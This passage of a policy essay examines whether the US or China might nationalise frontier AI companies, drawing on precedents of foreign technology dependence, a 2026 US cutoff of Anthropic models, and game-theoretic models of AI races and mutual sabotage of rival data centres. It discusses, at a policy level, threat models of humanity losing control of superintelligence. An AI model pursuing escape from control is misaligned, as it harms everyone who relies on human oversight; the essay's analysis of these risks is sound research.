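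If control means the final say over training and releases, American executives still had control as of December 2026, having lost it only during those weeks in the summer. Chinese officials have the final say over public releases in China. There is no public evidence that either government decides what its companies may train. So the forecast has partly come true in China but not yet in the United States.

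The speed of the US government's actions gives some support to the takeover forecast. In June it sent a letter shutting down a leading company's newest products within days of their launch, and the company obeyed. The government did this to prevent foreigners from using a model, and it could do more if it became frightened. But Trump discussed ownership only as a way to pay the public a dividend, and Sanders mostly wanted to spread wealth and power. Officials justified the measures they took towards frontier companies by citing hacking, foreign access and the needs of the armed forces. None of them cited the risk that people might lose control of AI, so the neglect forecast still describes American policy on that danger well.

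## What reliance on foreign hardware and software suggests about AI

Most governments have no domestic frontier AI company to pressure or buy. They already depend on foreign companies for most of their other computing. A Portuguese tax office, for example, might run Microsoft Windows on American-designed, Taiwanese-made processors and keep its records in an Amazon data centre. Both sides of the nationalisation debate can use this dependence as evidence.

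One argument takes this as a sign that governments will leave AI in other hands:

1. Governments run ministries, armies and hospitals on foreign chips, operating systems and clouds (computing power and storage that customers rent over the internet).
2. They know that a supplier, or the supplier's government, could spy on them or cut them off.
3. They accept the risk because the foreign products are better or cheaper.
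4. AI is one more product of this kind.
5. So governments will accept AI that they do not own.

The opposite argument starts from the exceptions:

1. Governments have sometimes decided that relying on a foreign product was dangerous.
2. They then banned it, subsidised a domestic alternative or bought into a manufacturer.
3. AI will come to look more dangerous than any of those products.
4. So governments will intervene at least as strongly, and some will take ownership.

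Neither argument has an obvious author, though *AI Nationalism*, a 2018 essay by Ian Hogarth, made an early argument similar to the second. Hogarth, a British investor who later chaired the UK government's AI Safety Institute, predicted that AI would transform economies and armies, and that governments would respond by supporting national champions and blocking foreign takeovers. His main example was DeepMind, a London company owned by Google. His prediction was more about governments protecting private companies than seizing them.

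### Dependence that governments live with

The European Union gets more than four-fifths of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing from outside its borders, according to official figures cited in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). Governments also rely on foreign suppliers in very sensitive areas. Amazon supplies a cloud to Britain's intelligence agencies (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026, *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*). Britain's nuclear submarines carry American missiles from a stock shared with the United States, although the warheads and the decision to fire are British.

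Governments' reliance on foreign hardware and software is weaker evidence about AI than it looks, because most of them had no alternative. Portugal can't make an advanced processor, so its use of foreign ones doesn't show what it would do if it could. Governments that have a choice are more informative. France's domestic intelligence agency began using software from the American company Palantir in 2016, after the terrorist attacks in Paris. In June 2026 the agency announced that it would switch to ChapsVision, a French firm, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. It had used Palantir for about ten years by then, and it chose another private supplier as the replacement.

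The European Commission could have gone further that month when it proposed a package of laws to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. The package would require only about 10% of public cloud contracts to meet a strong standard of European control, and suppliers from anywhere could compete for the rest. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, told The Parliament that the package was "very feeble" and that the Commission had weakened it under American pressure.

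### Telephone masts and antivirus software

In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from two Chinese companies, Huawei and ZTE, threatened American telephone networks. Small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. In 2020 Congress set up a programme to remove the equipment, but it did not fully fund the programme until December 2024, twelve years after the warning. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the programme's cost at $5 billion.

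Britain tried for longer to manage the risk. From 2010 Huawei paid for a centre near Oxford where security-cleared specialists inspected its equipment for British officials. In January 2020 the government decided that Huawei could supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of the new 5G mobile network. The United States then cut Huawei off from chips that depended on American technology, and British officials no longer felt they could vouch for the chips Huawei would use instead. That July the government banned new purchases and gave operators until the end of 2027 to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks.

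American officials did consider state ownership. In January 2018 a leaked National Security Council memo proposed that the government build and run the country's 5G network. The head of the Federal Communications Commission opposed the idea within a day, and the White House dropped it. In February 2020 Attorney General William Barr suggested that Americans and their allies take a controlling stake in Nokia or Ericsson, Huawei's European rivals. Larry Kudlow, the president's economic adviser, replied that the US government did not buy companies. Carriers in both countries eventually replaced much of the Chinese equipment with Nokia's and Ericsson's, so they still relied on foreign suppliers, but from friendlier countries.

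Officials removed Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus program, much more cheaply. Antivirus software can read almost everything on a computer and updates itself constantly, and the US government feared that Moscow could force the company to misuse that access. Kaspersky denied that it would help any government spy. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security gave federal agencies 90 days to start removing the program. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned its sale to anyone in the United States and banned updates from the end of September, and the company closed its American business. Here too, the government acted against a supplier it distrusted, but it did not want a state-owned replacement.

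### Factories and shares

Governments have spent far more on chips. In 2022 Congress set aside $39 billion to subsidise chip factories in the United States. Some of the biggest grants went to foreign companies, including $6.6 billion for the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to build in Arizona. Congress mainly wanted the factories to be in the country, whoever owned them.

The Trump administration then used some of this money to buy a stake in Intel. On 22 August 2025 it agreed to buy 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, or 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion. Of that, $5.7 billion came from grants that Intel had won but not yet received, and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the armed forces. Intel's shares closed at $24.80 that day, so the government paid about $1.9 billion less than the market price. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the deal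 would strengthen American leadership in semiconductors and help secure the country's technological edge.

The stake came with little power. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. It also got the right to buy another 5% at $20 a share, but only if Intel gave up majority ownership of its factory business. The administration thus used its stake to discourage Intel from selling the only American-owned factories that make advanced processors. Still, five years after Kudlow said that the government did not buy companies, the same president had bought part of one because the country relied on foreign hardware.

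Other governments have bought all or most of a business. A Japanese state fund bought JSR, which makes light-sensitive chemicals for chip factories, for about $6 billion in 2024. In the same year Britain's Ministry of Defence bought a small factory in County Durham that makes chips for fighter jets, and France bought 80% of a maker of undersea internet cables. In 2025 France agreed to buy the supercomputer business of Atos, a company in deep financial trouble, partly because French scientists use its machines to simulate nuclear weapons.

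So governments do have a habit of owning computing companies. TSMC began in 1987 with Taiwan's government as its largest shareholder, and the government still owns about 6%. But the owners in these cases all agreed to sell, and the prices were tiny compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that OpenAI or Anthropic would cost. The cases show that governments will buy a critical domestic supplier that is for sale, but they are much weaker evidence that a government will seize a thriving company from owners who want to keep it.

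### Build, buy or ban

A government can take property only within its own territory. If Portugal nationalised OpenAI's Portuguese operations, it would get an office and some contracts at most, and OpenAI could cut off the models that made them valuable. Britain is better placed, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it still wouldn't get Google's data centres in other countries. Nearly every state therefore has close to zero chance of nationalising a major AI project, however much its officials want to. That many governments haven't nationalised AI is no evidence about whether the United States or China will.

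Governments without a frontier company can build their own AI, buy someone else's or ban what they distrust. *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, published on Schneier on Security, argues that building is feasible because a state can train a public model without owning chip factories or data centres. A state could train a useful model this way, but a frontier model needs far more computing power than most states have. Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful public supercomputer, has 5,448 Nvidia Hopper chips. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft alone bought 485,000 Hopper chips in 2024, about 89 times as many.

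Even a whole continent struggles to match what large cloud companies invest. The European package aims for €422 billion ($490 billion) of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software. That is about $49 billion a year, or 7% of what five large cloud companies expected to invest in 2026. The Commission had not decided where the money would come from.

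Most governments therefore buy AI systems or computing capacity, and American companies now sell them "sovereign AI", meaning versions that a state can supposedly run without depending on foreign suppliers. Meinhardt and colleagues at Stanford University examined what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI offer under this label and concluded that the products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on the seller. Cloud services come in three main forms, and each leaves the state partly dependent on the American supplier.

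| Form of sovereign cloud | Who runs it | What the state gains | What still comes from the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud with extra controls | The American company | Data stays in the country, and the customer can hold the encryption keys | Everything else, under American law |
| Cloud run by a local partner | A local company | Some protection from American demands for data | Software and updates |
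| Disconnected cloud | Local staff with security clearance | It keeps working if the supplier cuts the connection | Equipment and new versions |

Microsoft and Amazon have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues take this as an admission that the companies could receive such an order. Their study also found publicly announced Nvidia projects in 25 countries. A government that owns a data centre full of Nvidia chips can keep using them, but it needs American permission to get more. Export controls delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, for example. Sellers can also back out. By July 2026 OpenAI had shelved a large British data centre project that it had announced as a contribution to the country's AI sovereignty.

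Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, reached a similar conclusion. They divided AI into layers, from minerals and electricity up to models and applications, and found that almost no country could supply them all. They recommend that governments map their dependencies and spread them among several partners. The two think tanks behind the paper receive money from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which would lose sales if countries became self-sufficient. But the finding rests mostly on who makes what, which outsiders can check.

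### When Washington cut off foreign users

Governments learned what losing access to AI would be like when a US export order made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. The order arrived at 5.21 pm Washington time, and Anthropic announced the shutdown the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but British users lost the model along with everyone else. Anthropic's older models kept working, which limited the disruption.

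European politicians treated the order as proof that Washington had a "kill switch". The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) used that phrase three days later, and Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity that somebody else could unplug. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, disputed that the order targeted Europe. Its analysis suggests that officials wanted to deal with a safety problem and that export control was the only legal tool available. This explanation of their motives is more likely, since Americans lost the models too. But a government deciding whether to depend on American AI has to consider what Washington can do, and the order showed that Washington can cut off an ally within hours without meaning to.

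When the allies lost access to the best models, they first asked for it back. The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, were meeting in Évian, France, that week. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) describes a plan to exempt a limited number of trusted partners from the ban. President Macron met Dario Amodei and Sam Altman and planned to press for European access, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Ursula von der Leyen argued that the allies already "use each other's trusted technology", The National (2026) reports.

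Allied governments had little say in the outcome. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in return for an end to the restrictions, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the US government on rules for future models, and report malicious use. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the ban. None of these terms gave allied governments a right to keep their access if the US restricted the models again.

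Some Europeans wanted to build AI capacity instead. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that Europe pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. The Decoder reported that some researchers wanted a huge joint investment, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* found many companies doing roughly the opposite of what the EU's plans recommend. Thales, a French defence company, had signed a partnership with Google for a "sovereign" cloud the month before.

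An older cutoff eventually ended in nationalisation. In the mid-1960s the United States refused to license powerful American computers for France's nuclear weapons programme. President de Gaulle's government responded in 1966 with the Plan Calcul, which created a national computer company, although some of its first machines used American designs. In 1982 France nationalised the company's successor, Bull. Bull lost heavily, and the state sold most of the company in the 1990s. The supercomputer business that France agreed to buy from Atos in 2025 descends from Bull.

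The French case is the best historical evidence for expecting a state to take ownership after losing access, but the link between the two is weak. Sixteen years passed between the Plan Calcul and the nationalisation, and in 1982 a new Socialist government was also nationalising banks and other large industrial groups. France also had a computer company to nationalise. The nearest French equivalent in AI is Mistral, whose models lagged behind the American ones in June 2026.

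### Chinese models inside American companies

The United States has also begun to worry about relying on foreign AI. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The committees had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies used Chinese models for tasks such as customer service and programming because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones.

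The chairmen themselves made the comparison with Huawei, and added DJI, whose cheap Chinese drones spread through American police forces, farms and power companies before the government restricted new models in December 2025. They think AI will be harder to remove. An inspector can find a radio on a mast, but may not find a model that a company has downloaded, altered, renamed and built into a product that other companies buy. The House Homeland Security Committee says that replacing such models can take months. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the larger warning that removing the models once they have spread would take years and cost taxpayers billions.

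The danger here is almost the reverse of the one Europeans discovered in June. Beijing can't switch off a Chinese model that an American company runs on its own computers, and nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded. Beijing could withhold the next version from foreign users, and the committee says Beijing has reportedly considered doing so. The chairmen wrote that a user could remove the safeguards from a powerful hacking model by Zhipu, a Chinese developer, for a few thousand dollars of computing. They also cited an attacker in South Korea who broke into several large banks and other financial institutions in the autumn, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

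According to Smalley, the chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that they also urged President Trump to support low-cost American AI. Their remedy is a partial ban and help for private competitors, much like the response to Huawei. The chairmen are convinced that the threat is greater this time, which is what the argument for nationalisation requires, but they still didn't propose any state ownership.

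### What a seizure would leave abroad

Taking over OpenAI or Anthropic wouldn't make the United States self-sufficient in AI. Tanner and colleagues count the country as a leader in computing hardware only "via design". TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. It prints the circuits with machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can supply, and the newest cost about $400 million each. According to the World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* (2026), China has spent $150 billion, partly on trying to copy the Dutch technology, and money alone evidently doesn't remove the dependence quickly.

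A seized company would keep the chips it already had, but it would soon fall behind without new ones. Suppose leading AI projects normally double their computing power every year. If war or a blockade stopped deliveries from Taiwan for two years, a nationalised project would have a quarter of the computing power it had planned for. The shortage would hurt American rivals just as much, but not Chinese developers that used Chinese chips.

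Foreign suppliers can limit a government takeover, as the Netherlands found in 2025. That September, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself the power to block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, without taking its shares. China responded by stopping exports from the Chinese plant where Nexperia finished most of its chips, and within weeks carmakers in several countries began to run short of chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

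The United States has more leverage than the Netherlands. Taiwan relies on American weapons, and ASML's most advanced machines contain a light source that the company makes in California. So neither supplier is likely to punish Washington for nationalising an AI company. But nationalisation would do nothing about the dependence on foreign supply that worries officials most. According to Lawfare, in filings on the administration's AI plan, OpenAI asked for more chip production in the United States, and other groups wanted key AI infrastructure there. A government worried about foreign supply would put money into chip factories before AI companies, as the Trump administration did when it bought a stake in Intel.

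### How far the comparison goes

AI differs from earlier computing products in ways that matter to both arguments.

| Product | Can the supplier switch it off? | How hard is it to replace? | Can it act by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips | Rarely, once delivered | Years, if nobody else makes them | No |
| Foreign cloud services | Yes | Months or years | No |
| Huawei's network equipment | Perhaps | Years, and billions of dollars | No |
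| Kaspersky's antivirus program | In effect, by ending updates | Days or weeks | Hardly |
| American frontier models | Yes, within hours | Days for a simple chatbot, longer for a built-in system | Increasingly |
| Chinese open-weight models | No | Months, or years once they spread | Increasingly |

So far, governments have cared most about whether the supplier is an ally. They banned Chinese and Russian products because of what the makers might do, but kept using American products whose makers could have done the same. The June cutoff weakened that distinction without ending it. If alliances hold, most rich democracies will probably keep renting American AI, with a second supplier in reserve where they can afford one. Switching AI suppliers is often easier than replacing telephone masts was, which also makes dependence easier to tolerate.

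The most important difference between AI and other foreign technology is that AI can act by itself. A ministry that uses Windows has to trust Microsoft and the US government. A ministry that lets an AI agent run its payments also has to trust that the agent will do what its makers intended, and the makers can't guarantee that. A state-owned agent would have the same problem. This gives governments a reason to restrict what AI may do, but not much reason to prefer a national owner.

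For the United States, decades of tolerated dependence prove very little. Take the 22% chance of nationalisation from the worked example at the start. A government that would one day nationalise AI would probably have used foreign computing products anyway, say with a probability of 90%. For a government that never would, say 95%. The tolerance then changes the chance of nationalisation to

(0.22 × 0.90) ÷ (0.22 × 0.90 + 0.78 × 0.95) ≈ 0.21.

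How governments behaved once they were alarmed is better evidence. Suppose that a government inclined to nationalise AI had only a 50% chance of dealing with Huawei and Kaspersky without taking ownership of anything, and that any other government had an 80% chance. The same calculation then lowers 22% to about 15%. A government comfortable with owning companies is more likely to make the Intel purchase, so that purchase would raise the figure again, perhaps most of the way back to 22%. These inputs are guesses, but no reasonable choice of them would make the history of Windows or Huawei decisive.

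Foreign products such as Windows and Huawei equipment could not have let their makers overpower the countries that used them. If US officials decide that AI could, they will face a threat that those products never posed. Portuguese officials may reach the same conclusion, but they will still have no frontier AI company to nationalise.

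## Whether state control would make governments attend to the risk

The United States and China have frontier AI companies they could nationalise. Officials who took them over could slow AI development or speed it up. Some people want a takeover because they expect officials to be more careful than executives, and others oppose one because they expect them to be less careful.

### Why a state might be more careful

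Each competing company has a reason to skip a safety test that would delay it by a month, because its rivals might skip the test too. A government that merged the companies would remove that pressure. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* lists less racing between Western projects as an effect of centralising them. It leaves open whether the harm from such races outweighs the benefit of companies competing on safety.

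A state also bears losses that shareholders can ignore. The owners of a company worth $475 billion, a rough value for Anthropic in early 2026, can't lose more than that. At $13 million per life, the deaths of all Americans would cost about $4,400 trillion, more than 9,000 times the company's value. But this argument is strongest for disasters that the owners would survive. Extinction would kill the executives too, and *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who both run companies that build frontier models, have put the risk from AI at 10% or more. The prospect of their own deaths hasn't stopped them, so it may not stop a president either.

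Governments might also find it easier than companies to reach a deal. In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Brian Tomasik wrote that an arms race between governments could easily be better than a "Wild West race" among a dozen private developers, who might find it impossible to coordinate. Suppose that each party to a pause has a 95% chance of keeping its word, whatever the others do. A pause between two governments would then have a 90% chance of holding, compared with 54% for a pause among twelve companies. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) study only two states in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, but they also expect that more players would make a moratorium harder to sustain.

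A government can bargain on behalf of companies it doesn't own. The United States could promise China that no American company would train a model above a certain size, and enforce the promise with a licensing law.

Such promises have a poor record. Tomasik quoted the political scientist Ted Greenwood, who concluded in 1986 that no arms control agreement had ever stopped the United States from developing a technology it wanted and was able to develop. Tomasik also mentioned successful bans, including the one on biological weapons, but the Soviet Union signed that ban in 1972 and secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. State ownership of the plant did not prevent the accident and made it easier to hide.

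In an online discussion of nationalisation, one participant proposed that the US government ban private work on AGI, hire the researchers who lost their jobs as a result, and present the project as an effort for all humanity. The government would then employ many people who worried about extinction. This participant thought officials were ignorant of the risk rather than indifferent to it. Another replied that the US government's most prominent message about AI was that it wanted to stay ahead of China, whereas the companies at least talked about benefiting the public. Britain's experience partly supports the first participant. The specialists its government hired persuaded the prime minister that the danger was close, although the government hired them without taking over a company.

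### Public ownership for the sake of democracy

Schneier and Sanders want OpenAI and Anthropic to become something like national laboratories if investors abandon them. Congress would oversee the research, and local or regional bodies would run the data centres as they run water and electricity. Their reasons are mainly democratic. They want AI models that are open, responsive to the public, free of paid brand promotion and trained only on properly licensed data.

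Schneier and Sanders say little about safety, but their plan could reduce the risk of extinction anyway. They want the laboratories to give up on replacing people with AGI, a goal they call "fanciful", and to limit training according to its costs and benefits to the public. A government that followed their advice would hold back from building superintelligence even if it didn't believe in the danger. But it might change its mind as soon as AGI stopped looking fanciful. Chinese companies, which Schneier and Sanders place only a few months behind, would also be free to continue.

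Ackerman wants the government to seize the AI companies and pay their owners nothing, for the sake of both democracy and safety. He describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs and its ownership as a matter of sovereignty. He cites Evan Hubinger's estimate of the extinction risk and attacks Anthropic's draft bill. He writes that the bill would let regulators step in only if more than 50 people were killed or seriously injured, or if damage exceeded $1 billion. But he also wonders whether the companies are building an extinction machine or merely committing fraud. Either would be a reason to distrust the owners, but it wouldn't show that officials would run the companies more safely.

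Ackerman's proposal to use the Defense Production Act makes that problem worse. The Act no longer lets presidents take property, and it mainly serves the armed forces. He objects to AI companies' growing role in the security agencies, but those agencies would probably gain the most influence from a seizure on grounds of national defence.

### Why a state might race

The basic reason to race, which David Chalmers reported from West Point in 2010, is that an American AI would be risky for the United States but a Chinese one would be far riskier. That makes sense if the main danger is what a foreign government would do with an AI it controlled. But if nobody can control a superintelligence, an American one is as dangerous to Americans as a Chinese one.

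A government could accept this and still race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. China might lose control of its superintelligence or gain a decisive military advantage, and the US government considers either outcome as bad as losing control of its own. Since 10% is less than 20%, a government that cares only about national survival builds it.

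The same choice looks much worse for humanity as a whole. If China would also have a 10% chance of losing control, the risk of extinction is 2% when the United States holds back and 10% when it builds. By building, the US government would avoid an 18% chance of Chinese domination but make extinction five times as likely.

The physicist Arthur Compton faced a similar choice during the Manhattan Project, when some scientists feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Compton later said it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. The scientists calculated that the chance was small, and the project continued. So a secret wartime state project did check whether it might cause extinction. But its scientists could work out the risk from known physics, and nobody can yet work out the risk from superintelligence that way.

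Katzke and Futerman think the case for racing undermines itself. A race makes sense only if the first superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage. AI would then have to improve so quickly that no rival could catch up, which would leave very little time to learn how to control it. The few people in charge of the system would also have an overwhelming advantage over everyone else in their own country, so American democracy might not survive even if the United States won the race.

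Katzke and Futerman also expect rivals to consider an attack before the project is finished. They see three ways to avoid this, but none supports racing. If rivals don't understand what superintelligence could do, the United States has no need to race them. If the project depends on secrecy, rivals will detect it from its data centres. And if rivals hold off because they expect to win, the race must be so close that nobody can spare time for safety.

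Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that the United States might lose the race. They also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so a declared American project meant to win a race could start one. Spies can count missiles but cannot measure the abilities of AI models, so both sides could go to war expecting to win. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that some analysts are less worried, including the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. If he is right, rivals have less reason to attack and the United States has less reason to race.

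Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* warns that if the United States centralised AI development to beat China, slowing down between human-level AI and superintelligence might become politically harder, even if it had a longer lead over China. The paper tentatively opposes centralising because of the danger of concentrated power.

MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* compares a US national project with three other futures. In the first, countries build the means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere and eventually use them. In the second, governments keep regulating companies lightly. In the third, countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage. "Bad lock-in" means the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

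| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

On these ratings, a national project would make it harder for terrorists to misuse AI but increase the danger of war and dictatorship, and it would not reduce the risk of losing control of AI. The ratings are MIRI's judgements, and its researchers expect that any project, state or private, that builds superintelligence soon will lose control of it. Someone who thought control was difficult but achievable would rate a careful state project more favourably.

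### How fear of catastrophe changes the race

A simple game between two countries shows when a government that knows the risk will still race. Each country either races to superintelligence or pauses. A country scores 10 if it wins safely and −10 if it loses to a rival that stays in control. In a catastrophe, both countries score −90. If both pause, both score 0. If both race, each is equally likely to win. The chance of catastrophe is the same whoever wins.

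If that chance is 5%, a country that races while its rival pauses can expect

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5 points.

The table gives one country's expected score in each case. The last column shows how likely its rival must be to pause for the country to do better by pausing.

| Chance of catastrophe | Only it races | Both pause | Both race | Only the rival races | Trust needed to pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
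| 5% | 5 | 0 | −4.5 | −14 | No amount is enough |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | −9 | −18 | 100% |
| 20% | −10 | 0 | −18 | −26 | 44% |
| 50% | −40 | 0 | −45 | −50 | 11% |

At a 5% chance of catastrophe, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would do better if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 10%, each country prefers to pause if it expects the other to pause, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. But even a government that put the chance at 50% would race if it felt sure that its rival was racing, because its payoff would be −45 instead of −50. A higher estimate of the risk doesn't stop the race by itself, but it lowers the amount of trust that a pause requires.

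The turning point depends on how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good victory is. It is 10% here because a catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which uses the same kind of game, puts it at 1% if a catastrophe is 99 times as bad, and at 50% if the two are equal.

The game also assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the danger, but Katzke and Futerman expect competition to draw effort away from research on controlling AI. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if one country races and 30% if both do. Joining a rival in the race is then worth −27 and staying out is worth −26, so a government would pause even if its rival didn't.

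Other models give similar results. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that somebody will build AGI and that countries choose only how fast to go. Restraint becomes stable if the shared harm from haste is greater than what a country can expect to gain by speeding up alone. They also let countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. By their formula, restraint gets harder to maintain as AGI comes closer if the prize outweighs the risk, and easier if the risk outweighs the prize.

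Roussel and colleagues assume that racing brings a 15% chance of catastrophe and that a country which pauses for safety can still win later. For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all contest, with little doubt about what superintelligence requires, their formulas imply that both will race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, and that both will pause if it is more than about 8.9 times as bad. Between those values, each will do what it expects the other to do. When one country is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the other cuts corners to catch up. So if the American government took over its country's AI companies while they were ahead, it might be willing to pause but still fail to get China to do the same.

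All these models treat a country as one rational player. One reader of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* observed that superintelligence could let an individual leader live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age, so that leader might value winning far more than the country as a whole would.

### Whether rivals would sabotage a national project

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, argued that rivals would sabotage an American crash project to build superintelligence. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, explains that they expect countries to launch cyberattacks on foreign data centres, or even to bomb the computers and power supplies. The argument has five steps:

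1. A country that controlled the first superintelligence could dominate the others, and a country that lost control of one would endanger them all.
2. Other governments will realise this before anyone finishes building it.
3. They will be able to tell how far a rival project has got.
4. They will be able to stop or delay it at a price they are willing to pay.
5. So countries that race will suffer sabotage, and countries that foresee this will not race.

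If the argument is right, governments could hold AI back without taking extinction risk seriously, because fear of a rival's power would be enough. Private projects could also provoke sabotage, but a national project would make its purpose obvious and put the targets in fewer places.

The second step contradicts the forecast that governments will neglect the risk. Peter Wildeford, who asked Ozzie Gooen in 2021 what government concern would look like, is sceptical of mutual sabotage, as his title *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* suggests. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published by AI Frontiers, says that Wildeford and Delaney doubt powerful states have the foresight to consider such aggressive measures. It replies that national security officials will understand the stakes, and that even allies would be alarmed if a country let AI design its own successors with little human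 oversight. The events of 2026 support the reply with regard to AI's power, since intelligence agencies now treat AI as a major threat.

The fourth step is plausible if governments are willing to use force. Cyberattacks might close a data centre for only days or weeks, and the United States has dozens of large sites. Physical attacks could do more damage and, as Harris and Harris reported, could be cheap.

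The third step is the weakest. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies a key assumption, that there is some level of progress outsiders can watch for and interrupt in time. A rival can't tell from satellite pictures whether a project's newest model is about to start improving itself. Striking too early risks a war over a project that might have failed, and striking too late achieves nothing. Spies could help, but *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that security would have to be tight enough to stop terrorists from stealing the models and loose enough for rival states to see and sabotage the work. A government that wanted to win would try to keep rivals out by moving its computers underground and screening its staff.

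### Whether to warn governments

If officials might respond to a warning by racing to build AI, people who fear extinction have a reason to keep quiet. In 2013, Tomasik considered promoting international cooperation without explaining why, but he thought the danger of speaking openly was small. He wrote that films had already made the idea of extremely powerful AI familiar, and that governments couldn't design inspections or restrictions for a technology they didn't understand. He also thought that officials who heard the warning decades in advance would be more likely to negotiate than to panic, since they would lose little by delaying.

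The point about familiarity is even stronger now that the companies openly say what they are building, but the one about time no longer helps, because many forecasters expect superintelligence within a few years.

*The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom* argues that the best futures have a US government that is very awake to AGI, but that the worst have one that is nearly as awake. The two-country game suggests why. Suppose that officials put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and that a warning convinces them that victory is worth 30 points instead of 10. The chance of catastrophe above which they prefer a mutual pause rises from 10% to 25%, so a government that would have kept the pause now prefers to race. If the same warning also persuades them that the chance of catastrophe is 30%, they are willing to pause again. People who warn governments therefore need to be at least as convincing about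 AI's danger as about its power.

They also need to convince more than one government. Abraham and colleagues argue that cooperation requires common knowledge of the risk, which means Washington and Beijing must each know about it and know that the other knows. A public warning might create this common knowledge, but a private briefing in Washington can't.

In June 2026 David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that the companies' warnings invited nationalisation. He may be right, since executives who say their product could kill everyone give officials an obvious reason to take control of it. But a company that believed its own warnings and kept quiet would be putting its independence ahead of everybody's survival. Silence wouldn't protect that independence for long either. Officials cut off access to Mythos and Fable that same month because they feared what foreigners could do with the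 models, and they would have learned this from the models even without the companies' warnings.
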